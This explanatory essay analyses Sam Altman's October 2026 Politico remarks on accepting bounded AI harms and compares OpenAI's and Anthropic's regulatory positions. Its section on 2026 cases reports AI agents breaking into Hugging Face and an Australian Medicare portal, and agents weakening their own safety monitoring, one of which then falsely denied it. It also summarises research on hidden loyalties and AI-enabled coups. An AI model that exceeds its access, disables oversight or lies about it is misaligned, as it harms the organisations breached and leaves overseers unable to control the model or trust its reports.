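# How OpenAI and Anthropic differ on AI regulation, as described by Sam Altman in October 2026

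## What Altman said and the circumstances in which he said it

OpenAI and Anthropic are artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the competing Claude models. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Both men want governments to regulate AI, but they disagree about how heavily.

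Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with several of his colleagues. The website Frontier Voices says he left because he doubted that OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the world's most valuable startup and also the most isolated leader in AI, with strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. In March, Goldman (2026) had already written about a feud between Anthropic and OpenAI in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

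Much of their argument depends on the term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model loses that status as newer ones overtake it, and laws and proposals define the term differently. One example of a frontier model is Astra, which OpenAI was about to release in early September 2026. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, a level that the company believes calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The Trump administration was reviewing the model before its release, under a voluntary framework that could give officials access to such models for up to 30 days.

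### The weeks before the interview

Altman spoke to Politico at an awkward time for his company. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software and the internet) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other agents had got into Australian government data. Anthropic had similar troubles. According to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it disclosed in September that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In mid-September, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Altman backed him the same day. On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives, including Amodei, at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary safety agreement.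 *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went in Altman's place. OpenAI had also just announced a pause in developing its most advanced models, after one of them showed signs of dangerous behavior.

### The exchange with Politico

Politico published the interview on Sunday, 4 October 2026, for the first edition of Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast that launched the next day. Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter at Politico and co-author of the newsletter, interviewed Altman. They also discussed the White House agreement, Trump's order to rename AI "superintelligence", and Musk, whom Altman called a bully.

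Altman's remarks about Anthropic came in reply to a question that journalists have reported in two ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he was asked where OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, describes Altman as comparing his worldview with Amodei's. Two people can have very different outlooks on technology and still support much the same law, so Altman's reply is a weaker claim if it describes a wide gap in worldview than if it describes a wide gap in policy.

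Altman replied, "I think there's a lot of daylight", meaning a lot of distance between the two companies. Accounts differ in the order in which they present his next remarks. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) next quotes him on the idea that only one lab should have the technology. Altman said he disagreed with this idea but understood the people who hold it. They think the technology will become so powerful and so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", and that this lab would make sure nothing bad happened and work out how to "dole out the benefits". Altman called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

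Letting only one organization hold the strongest AI trades access for safety. Nobody outside the organization can use that AI for fraud or break-ins, and the organization can watch for anything worse. But everyone else depends on its judgment about who gets what, and when. Altman granted that the people he had in mind were responding to a real danger, but he objected to this dependence.

He then said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer, and for the sake of "people having the agency". OpenAI's "lighter touch" stance on regulation, he said, involves accepting that "some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience". Resilience seems to mean the defenses and habits that people develop as they live with a new technology, which implies a period when those defenses are not yet ready. His examples of bad things were major hacks,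 scams and other misuse. He would turn down a guarantee that none of these would happen, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Read literally, that means at least a hundred times as much good as bad. The reports of the interview contain no figures to support that estimate, so it is best read as an expression of confidence.

In this passage Altman combined two arguments, as people do in conversation. The first is that the benefits outweigh the harms, which evidence could in principle disprove. The second is that people should be free to decide for themselves what to do with a powerful tool. Someone could hold that view even if the benefits and harms were much closer to equal than Altman expects.

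Altman returned to agency when he discussed how AI could go badly. Most of the safety debate concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. In remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, Altman said that restricting access too severely "also is a way that this can go horribly wrong", because people would then be "shut out" of power and benefits that ought to be theirs. On this view, such restrictions would be a failure even if they prevented every accident.

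Altman ruled out some risks. "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand," he said, in exchange for benefits, liberty and agency, but "don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk". His example of a catastrophic risk was "a serious loss of control to AI". A scam or an ordinary hack is bounded in the sense that the damage has a limit, and people broadly know how such things work. Altman's distinction therefore depends on the size of a possible harm and how well people understand it, and his phrasing leaves out how likely the harm is.

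Altman stressed that he was not arguing for a free-for-all, and Wheatley reported that he supports tough regulation in some areas. OpenAI's lighter-touch stance limits restrictions and testing to frontier models, leaving developers free to release powerful models that are a generation or two behind. Altman had given Congress a version of this policy in June, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for official approval before a model's release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. By October, "lighter touch" fairly clearly meant that the government should be able to test the strongest models, but developers should not have to wait for its permission to release them.

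### What the headlines changed

Many readers will have learned of the interview from a headline, and several headlines changed what Altman said. He said that the world "should" accept some bad things, which is a recommendation that listeners can reject. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline made it something the world "has to" do. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) went further by using "suffer", a verb that appears nowhere in the remarks the article quotes. Forster's headline refers to a "terrifying proclamation" without indicating what Altman proclaimed.

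A different problem is that two headlines present paraphrases of Altman as quotations. Stanciuc (2026) titled her article *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, but the sentence she quotes from him in the article has "some bad things happening". Kanchwala's headline, *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, also puts a paraphrase in quotation marks. "Harm" is a reasonable gloss on "bad things", but neither headline makes clear that Altman's surrounding remarks excluded catastrophic harm.

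Altman objected to restrictions on who may use AI, but he supported Anthropic's call for slower development. He had endorsed that call three weeks earlier and, by Wheatley's account, still agreed with it in the interview. The summary at the head of *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) therefore wrongly describes him as "pushing back" against it. A person can consistently want slower progress at the frontier and wide access to existing AI.

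The most important change came from leaving out how Altman introduced the point. Most journalists began their main quotation at "We believe that the world should accept", straight after mentioning Anthropic or Amodei. As a result, the sentence reads as a description of Anthropic, as though Amodei's company refused to tolerate any scam or hack. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) has a longer version, in which Altman introduces the point as a difference between OpenAI and "some of the stricter AI safety people", a looser group in which he may or may not have been counting Anthropic. Forster, who used the shorter version, presented it as the "one crucial respect" in which OpenAI differs from its rival.

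### Whose view the single laboratory was

The same question applies to the remark about San Francisco. In the published wording, Altman did not say that Anthropic wants to be the one laboratory that holds the technology. He attributed the idea to "people who are like" that, without naming anyone. Stanciuc also wrote "some people" in her paraphrase, though she added that her publication had not seen the full interview.

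The context still suggested that Altman meant Anthropic. Bordelon had asked about Anthropic, and Altman had just said how far apart the two companies were. Anthropic is also a laboratory in San Francisco, though this is a weaker clue because OpenAI is too. Altman had made a similar remark in April 2026, on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance, where he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for Claude Mythos, a model that the company was holding back from public release. The news site index.vn reported him as saying there that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". Both times, he was discussing Anthropic but attributed the motive to unnamed people. The few who would hold AI were a group in his April remark and only one in his October remark.

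Kanchwala explicitly interpreted the remark as Altman's response to a charge of regulatory capture that technology advisers close to Trump have made against Anthropic. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Her reading is plausible, but capture would normally leave several large companies in place, including OpenAI, and it can occur without anyone believing that one laboratory should control AI. Evidence that Anthropic's proposals favor big developers would therefore not show that Anthropic holds the view Altman described.

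The fairest account is that Altman attributed the single-laboratory view to unnamed people in an answer about Anthropic, and left his listeners to connect the two. He was more direct at the DealBook Summit in November, when he said he did not know whether Anthropic's way of developing AI was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). In October he had criticized unnamed people for being too cautious about letting the public use AI, whereas in November he questioned whether Anthropic was careful enough in building it. The two criticisms are compatible, but they make it hard to place the companies on a single scale from cautious to bold.

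In a short response to the interview, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the rules the company proposes apply only to frontier models, Stanciuc reported. The response addressed how widely regulation would apply, but not the rest of Altman's argument. It is consistent with an earlier statement on American leadership in AI, in which Amodei played down the danger of a state law, arguing that it "only applies to the largest companies". However, a test based on company size can give different results from one based on model capability.

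If the spokesperson's description is accurate, both companies say they would regulate only frontier models, so any difference must be in where each draws the line or in what each would require of the models above it. They differ on at least one requirement. Amodei has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety authority, that could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, whereas in June Altman was asking Congress not to require approvals.

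### The claims inside the answer

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, objected to this whole way of following the subject. Altman was in the middle of a "media blitz", she wrote, and it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. She has a point, and it is a good reason to set an interview beside what the two companies have proposed, released and lobbied for. His answer contains at least seven claims, and some could be true while others are false:

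- OpenAI and Anthropic are far apart on regulation. Sunil and Kanchwala both wrote that the two positions had recently moved closer.
- AI in the hands of the general public will do vastly more good than harm, even while society's defenses are catching up.
- Regulators and developers can tell bounded risks from catastrophic ones early enough to treat them differently. An agent that breaks into another company's systems looks like an ordinary hack in its effects and like a loss of control in its cause.
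- Shutting people out of AI would be a disaster in its own right, comparable with the accidents that restrictions are meant to prevent.
- Anthropic, or people who think as it does, would have one laboratory hold the technology, or would support rules that lead there.
- OpenAI would apply its rules to fewer models than Anthropic would. Anthropic's spokesperson in effect denied this.
- OpenAI's stance is in practice the lighter one, in the laws it supports and the models it releases as well as in what its chief executive tells reporters.

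## Which harms society should accept

Altman argues that society should tolerate "some bad things" when the risks are bounded, meaning limited and understood, but that no benefit could justify catastrophic risks. His only example of a catastrophe in the interview was losing control of AI, but three weeks earlier he had also warned about concentrated power. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post on X in which he wrote that AI progress could "go very badly" if humans lost control of AI, or if one person, company or country gained enormous power through it. He called the route between these two outcomes a "narrow middle path".

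His argument for accepting bounded risk has four premises. He never set them out in this order, but all of them appear in the interview:

- People will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.
- Preventing all misuse would require shutting most people out.
- Society builds resilience by meeting limited harms and learning to deal with them.
- Catastrophic risk is never part of the bargain.

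### Whether the good outweighs the bad

Altman is probably right about the ratio of harmless to harmful uses, if one counts by number. Most people use chatbots for ordinary work, such as letters, code and homework, and scammers are a small share of users. He also expects large gains for the economy. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* quotes him predicting "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses" ever seen.

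Counting uses is a poor way to weigh them, though, because one theft can do more harm than millions of useful letters do good. Altman's ratio also covers only the good and bad "stuff" that people do with AI. TechSpot answered him with a list of harms that included job losses, pollution and noise from data centers, and plagiarism, few of which are misuse in Altman's sense. A clerk who loses her job to software hasn't been scammed or hacked, but her loss should still count. TechSpot, in turn, understated the benefits. Its writer found them hard to list and placed most of them in science, ignoring the everyday usefulness that keeps people coming back to chatbots.

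Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, questioned who receives the benefits. International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that hospitals and insurers buy AI tools because they can make money from them, with the patient "getting lost in the shuffle". Neither he nor Altman offered figures. Even if benefits did outnumber harms a hundred to one, that would not settle his complaint, because some people could still receive mostly harms.

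### What it would take to prevent all misuse

Taken literally, the claim that preventing all misuse means shutting people out is hard to dispute. A model that can draft a bank's letter to its customers can also draft a scammer's imitation of it, and the two requests are often indistinguishable. To stop every imitation, a company would have to refuse to write letters for anyone it doesn't know.

Even that would not be enough, because other developers would still serve the swindlers. According to Sunil, Altman told Vanity Fair that rival open-source models would bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. Altman has a commercial interest in that warning, but if he is right, restricting only OpenAI and Anthropic cannot eliminate misuse.

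But hardly anyone proposes eliminating all harm. Many measures fall between unrestricted access and no release at all, such as age checks, monitoring for accounts that behave like scam operations, or a delay before release so that software makers can fix flaws a new model might exploit. Each reduces access somewhat and prevents some harm. Altman's refusal to pursue perfect safety at the expense of everything else is reasonable, but it gives no guidance on whether the next safeguard is worth a modest loss of access.

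### How resilience develops

Altman expects society to work out its defenses as it goes. "Society and the model will evolve together," he said in August, according to SiliconANGLE. Solid experience supports this. Banks became good at detecting card fraud by suffering a lot of it, and email providers learned to filter spam in much the same way. A harm exposes a weakness, somebody repairs it, and the next attempt fails. The first competent forger would easily fool people who had never heard of a forged voice on the telephone.

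This kind of learning works only if the victim survives, somebody notices the harm and tells those who can act on it, and the next attack is similar enough to the last for the fix to work. Air travel became safe partly because independent investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can ground faulty aircraft; more flying alone would not have been enough. Resilience therefore often depends on the kind of official oversight that a lighter-touch approach might leave out, and Altman's support for government testing suggests that he accepts some of this.

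The speed of AI progress is a harder problem for the resilience argument. In early September, Altman told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon and would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). A defense that took a year to build may be of little use against a model that arrives six months later. The argument is therefore strongest for powerful models a generation or two behind the frontier, because defenders have had time to study what they can do. For frontier models, it is a reason to go slower, because defenders have not had that time.

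### Whether anyone can rule out catastrophe

In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman told the editor of Fortune that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. It is hard to see how any frontier developer could fully avoid such gambles. "We have not solved alignment," Altman has said, meaning the problem of making AI systems share human values. Sunil also quotes him as nervous about rumors that some people would continue training because their model "is a nice guy". While alignment remains unsolved, training a more capable model carries some chance of disaster, so a developer has to decide how large a chance to tolerate.

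Altman has given only an upper limit on the risk he would accept from AI. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that in July he would not estimate the chance of human extinction. Sunil reports that he told Fortune he would not accept a 10% chance of AI killing people before the decade is out, and insisted that OpenAI had not run such a risk and would not. Shontell reports that Elon Musk puts the probability of doom at 10% to 20% and Amodei puts it at 10% to 25%. Those estimates have no deadline, so they do not exactly match Altman's, but they suggest that two of his main competitors think the industry is somewhere near his limit. A 10% limit is also very high, and it leaves open whether he would accept a 1% risk.

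### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows why a small chance matters so much. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model to everyone. Over the model's lifetime, people will gain $1,000 billion from it, while scams, hacks and other ordinary harms will cost $10 billion. The gains are a hundred times the harms, which is literally "orders of magnitude" more, and the net gain is $990 billion.

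If the release also has a 1-in-200 chance of leading to a disaster costing $500,000 billion, the expected loss (the disaster's cost multiplied by its probability) is $2,500 billion. On average, the release now does $1,510 billion more harm than good, even though it has a 99.5% chance of going very well. To break even, the chance of disaster would have to be no higher than 990 divided by 500,000, or just under 0.2%. If the disaster cost ten times as much, the chance would have to be ten times smaller, and if the loss had no limit, any chance above zero would be too high.

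The company could still go ahead if its testers could recognize and stop a disastrous release beforehand. The table shows the average result for testers of different ability, ignoring the small benefit lost whenever they stop a release.

| Share of disastrous releases that testers catch | Remaining chance of disaster | Average result of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $1,510 billion loss |
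| Half | 0.25% | $260 billion loss |
| Four in five | 0.1% | $490 billion gain |
| All | 0% | $990 billion gain |

The ordinary benefits are a hundred times the ordinary harms in every row. The loss becomes a gain when testers can tell the two kinds of harm apart in advance, which in this example means catching about six disasters in ten. Testers need that ability however confident Altman is about the benefits.

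The same method can also support Altman's position. Much of the danger may arise inside the laboratory, during training and testing, and restricting public access would not prevent it. Suppose that restricting the model to its developer lowers the chance of disaster only from 0.5% to 0.4%. The restriction then saves $500 billion in expected losses but gives up $990 billion in net benefits, so wide release is better, though never building the model would be better than either. The comparison also becomes useless if both sides can claim an unlimited loss, and Altman comes close to claiming one when he lists concentrated power alongside loss of control.

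### Three cases from 2026

Many harms pass only one of Altman's tests, unlike scams, which are both limited and well understood, and loss of control, which is neither. The two companies have used nearly the same standard for size. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used much the same figures to define severe harm in its April 2025 version. All of the following cases fall far below those figures.

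State governments have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users and people around them. Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Altman at the start of June. He alleges that ChatGPT contributed to harms including the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded five. Eight more state attorneys general sued ten days after Altman's interview appeared. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

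Each of these harms is "bounded," odd as that word is for a death, but their total has no obvious limit because a single fault in the product can recur in conversations with an enormous number of people. The danger was also less familiar than fraud, since few people had thought much about a machine that talks a lonely person deeper into a delusion. OpenAI was in the best position to investigate it because it could study how people used the product, which outsiders mostly could not. If the allegations are true, the people harmed were users, their families, and bystanders in Florida who had no part in any conversation with ChatGPT. Courts may later make OpenAI pay for some of that harm. Altman's ratio of good uses to bad ones doesn't account for such cases, because a teenager in despair who turns to a chatbot is not misusing it.

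The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved far more money and was much easier to understand. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

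This loss was bounded, since thieves cannot take more than an exchange holds. Binance was best placed to foresee it, because it controlled what its own tool could reach. The loss fell first on Binance, and falls on its customers to the extent that the company does not reimburse them. Of the three cases, this one best supports Altman's position. Keeping AI from the general public would not have protected a business from the hijacking of its own tool, and other exchanges can now check theirs. But United Nations investigators have reported for years that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programs, so even a bounded theft can help pay for weapons whose harm has no clear limit.

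OpenAI's agents did less damage than the Binance thieves, and whether society should accept that damage is a harder question. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

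These break-ins had limited effects, but they were caused by the agents' own behavior, which OpenAI does not fully understand. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Altman advised accepting "risks that we understand", and these incidents do not meet that test, however little harm they did.

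Only OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. The organizations that were harmed had never agreed to take part, and a delay of about three months kept the Australians from learning anything from the breach. Tangermann read Altman as asking for a "pass" for the industry while its models break into government systems. That reading is unfair, because Altman was talking about what people do with AI and explicitly excluded loss of control. But he listed "major hacks" among the tolerable harms only weeks after the public had learned of break-ins by his company's own agents, and he did not make clear whether he meant hacks by people using AI or by AI agents acting on their own.

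### Who agreed to the bargain

Much of the public reaction was hostile. Forster called Altman's message "chilling". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and an AI skeptic, said Altman was telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

DeSantis had a more substantial objection, about consent. Sunil reported that his first reply was "no dice" and that he would not have "a handful of tech oligarchs" settling questions of safety for everyone else. "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," DeSantis said in West Palm Beach in mid-October, adding that citizens should look to protect people from potential harm as the technology develops. He also described many AI developers as "transhumanists" who would be comfortable with machines displacing people from their central role, though Altman had declared himself "unapologetically on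 Team Humanity" a month earlier.

The objection about consent would hold even if all of Altman's numbers were right. A surgeon who is certain that an operation will help still needs the patient's permission. OpenAI keeps releasing models while the world is still deciding, so it would be a weak defense for Altman to say that he was only giving an opinion, as anyone may, about what the world "should" do.

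A better reply is that no policy on a powerful technology has everyone's consent. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, many of whom never meaningfully agreed to the risk. Most people tolerate this because elected legislatures set the rules and can change them. Strict limits on AI would also harm people who were never asked, such as patients whom a faster discovery might have helped. DeSantis's complaint about oligarchs applies just as well to a laboratory that decides on its own to keep a powerful model to itself.

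I find this reply's appeal to legislatures only half convincing for AI in 2026. Congress had not passed a law on the technology when Altman spoke, and Tangermann dismissed the White House agreement as "toothless" and only "morally binding". According to International Business Times, DeSantis had pushed for a state "bill of rights" on AI but failed because leaders in the Florida House thought the federal government should handle the matter. Florida then asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. Altman's appeal to agency doesn't solve this problem either, because it only supports letting adults take chances with their own time and money, which doesn't help Hugging Face.

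### Amodei on the same trade

Altman has tended to describe his opponents as people who care too little about freedom. In August he spoke of people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a veiled reference to Amodei. Amodei's essays do not fit that description well. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argued that most people underestimate the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He wrote that he focused on the risks because they were what stood between humanity and that future.

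In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called for rules that impose the least burden necessary. He worried more about biological attacks than about cyberattacks, because he thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people and defenders had some hope of keeping up with them. This reasoning is close to Altman's argument about resilience, but Amodei applied it to cyberattacks and not to biological attacks.

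Anthropic does not appear to have ever asked for zero misuse. The regulator that Amodei has proposed would test models against a standard of public safety, and the company told Politico that the rules would cover only frontier models. Its clearest statement on misuse is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same request. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. The constitution also accepts some misuse, since it allows other tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit is high.

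The two men may still disagree about attacks on important computer systems. TechRadar reports that in June Amodei warned that the latest Mythos model could put the financial sector and infrastructure at risk, whereas Altman includes "major hacks" among the harms the world should accept. Altman has not explained how severe a hack he would tolerate, and hacks can range from closing one hospital's booking system for a day to stopping a country's payments for a month. OpenAI was more cautious than his phrase implies when it gave Astra a "critical" rating.

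## Control by a single laboratory and access to the strongest models

Few people, if any, seem to have publicly argued that one private company should own the most powerful AI. The closest published proposals would put a single laboratory under governments. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that several countries would run together while a moratorium stopped everyone else from building AI as advanced. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.) An earlier precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union refused.

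The view Altman attributed to unnamed people therefore has few open defenders, at least as he stated it. The reasoning behind it is stronger than the small number of defenders suggests, and Altman said he understood it.

### Why fewer holders might be safer

Suppose a new kind of model is too dangerous to release, and any competent laboratory that builds one has a 90% chance of recognizing the danger. If only one laboratory has the model, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%. If five have it and each judges independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% (one minus 0.9 to the power of five). A single release is enough to cause the harm, however careful the other four are. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse" in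 a 2016 paper.

Competition may also make each laboratory's judgment worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can go faster by skimping on safety. In their model, more teams or more hostility between teams can raise the danger. A laboratory with no rivals could spend an extra year on tests without losing its lead.

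A single holder could also deal with misuse more easily, because a swindler it turned away would have no other provider to try. It could share many of the benefits without sharing the model, for example by using the model to design a vaccine and publishing only the vaccine. People already accept this arrangement from the operators of the reactors that make medical isotopes, and Altman's phrase "dole out the benefits" is an unkind description of it.

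The 41% figure assumes that the five laboratories make their mistakes independently. But they hire from the same small pool of researchers and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together, and five may not be much worse than one. The comparison also reverses if holding a model back is the worse mistake. Suppose the model is safe and would save many lives, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it. With a single laboratory, the world would go without the model one time in ten. With five independent laboratories, that would happen only once in 100,000 times, because all five would have to withhold it.

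People who expect the next models to bring mostly scams and ordinary hacks have good reason to want several holders of the strongest models, while those who think one bad release could do irreversible harm have good reason to want very few.

A monopoly would be difficult to establish. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Chinese developers had matched the best models of both American companies, mostly with open-weight models that anyone can download. That overstates their progress, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind, but a lead of a few months is far from a monopoly. Creating one would require stopping every other capable developer, including those in China, which no private company could do. A government or an alliance might, but it would then hold both the technology and the means to suppress everyone else's.

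### Why Altman counts concentrated power as a disaster

Altman gave his fullest account of the danger in August, on David Senra's podcast. Wheatley reported that Altman thought the fear of losing control of AI could put a few companies or people in charge of it, because frightened people will give up a lot to whoever promises to protect them. TechRadar took him to mean that governments should not regulate AI. That reading goes further than his stated policy, since he had asked Congress two months earlier to fund government testing.

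The worry long predates Altman's rivalry with Amodei. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Elon Musk over who would run the company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

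Altman assumes that whoever alone holds much stronger AI would gain power that nobody else could check, and that wide access would prevent this. The most detailed research on the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They note that an ordinary coup needs many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the offices running, so a would-be dictator can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a would-be dictator no longer needs their cooperation.

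Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into its models, and an army or ministry could later adopt them without knowing about it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Exclusive access is the danger closest to the one Altman describes. It becomes more serious once AI does much of AI research, because a laboratory a few months ahead could widen its lead quickly, before outsiders realized what it had.

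A laboratory's own rules might not restrain its leader. Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that "no one person should be trusted here" and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Anthropic's safeguard is a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its board, but it has never been tested in a comparable dispute. If boards struggle to control companies even when there are several strong competitors, they would be a weak check on a single laboratory that controlled the strongest models.

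This evidence supports Altman's fear more than his remedy, because access to a model is different from control over it. ChatGPT is a service that OpenAI can monitor, change or withdraw. OpenAI keeps the model and the chips to run a great many copies of it. A subscription is useful to a shopkeeper, but it would not help her much if OpenAI, or a government that had taken OpenAI over, abused its power.

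*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that developers disclose what their systems can do and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties in them. It also proposes giving the strongest capabilities at the same time to several institutions that can check one another, such as different branches of government, so that none of them could use AI to overpower the rest. These measures don't require the general public to have the strongest model.

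Wide access could make some seizures of power easier. If AI can plan and carry out attacks on a country's communications, a plot that once needed hundreds of specialists might need only a few people, and more small groups could attempt one as such models spread. The danger is smaller if people use the models through a company that can detect such a plot and cut off the plotters' access. But a company that can do this also has much of the power over its users that Altman worries about.

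### Four arrangements that look alike from outside

Altman's remark about a laboratory in San Francisco does not distinguish between several arrangements in which most people cannot use the strongest model. They differ in who can use it and who could end the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can use the strongest model | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of one laboratory | The laboratory and anyone it chooses | The laboratory, or a government able to compel it |
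| Restricted release | Chosen or vetted users, while the public gets a weaker model or none | The developer, or any rival that releases an equal |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | The developer, or any rival that releases an equal |
| Government control | Whoever officials allow | Officials, courts or a new legislature |

The most important difference is competition. A company that restricts its best model while others are close behind has only a temporary advantage, and customers who dislike its choices can wait or go elsewhere. A monopoly could keep the same restriction for as long as it wanted. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected organizations was therefore a much smaller exercise of power than the one Altman described, though it would look the same to someone without access.

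These arrangements can overlap. A government could nationalize a laboratory and make it a monopoly, or it could leave five companies in private hands and decide which of their models go on sale. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the first possibility and concludes that merging the leading Western efforts would probably be a mistake, mainly because of the power the merged project would hold. Forethought's researchers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, so someone can share the fear that Altman ascribed to his opponents and still reject a single laboratory.

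### What Anthropic has asked for

Amodei has written about the power of AI companies more bluntly than Altman has. *The Adolescence of Technology* considers who might use AI to seize or abuse power. According to Blockchain News, Amodei lists the Chinese Communist Party first, then democratic governments, then AI companies. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* quotes him admitting it was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position to name AI companies as the next level of risk.

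His reasons, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), are that the companies already have data centers, models, expertise and, for some of them, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He thought a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers, and he wrote that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". According to Blockchain News, he also urged the companies to promise publicly not to build military hardware in secret, use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their AI into a propaganda tool.

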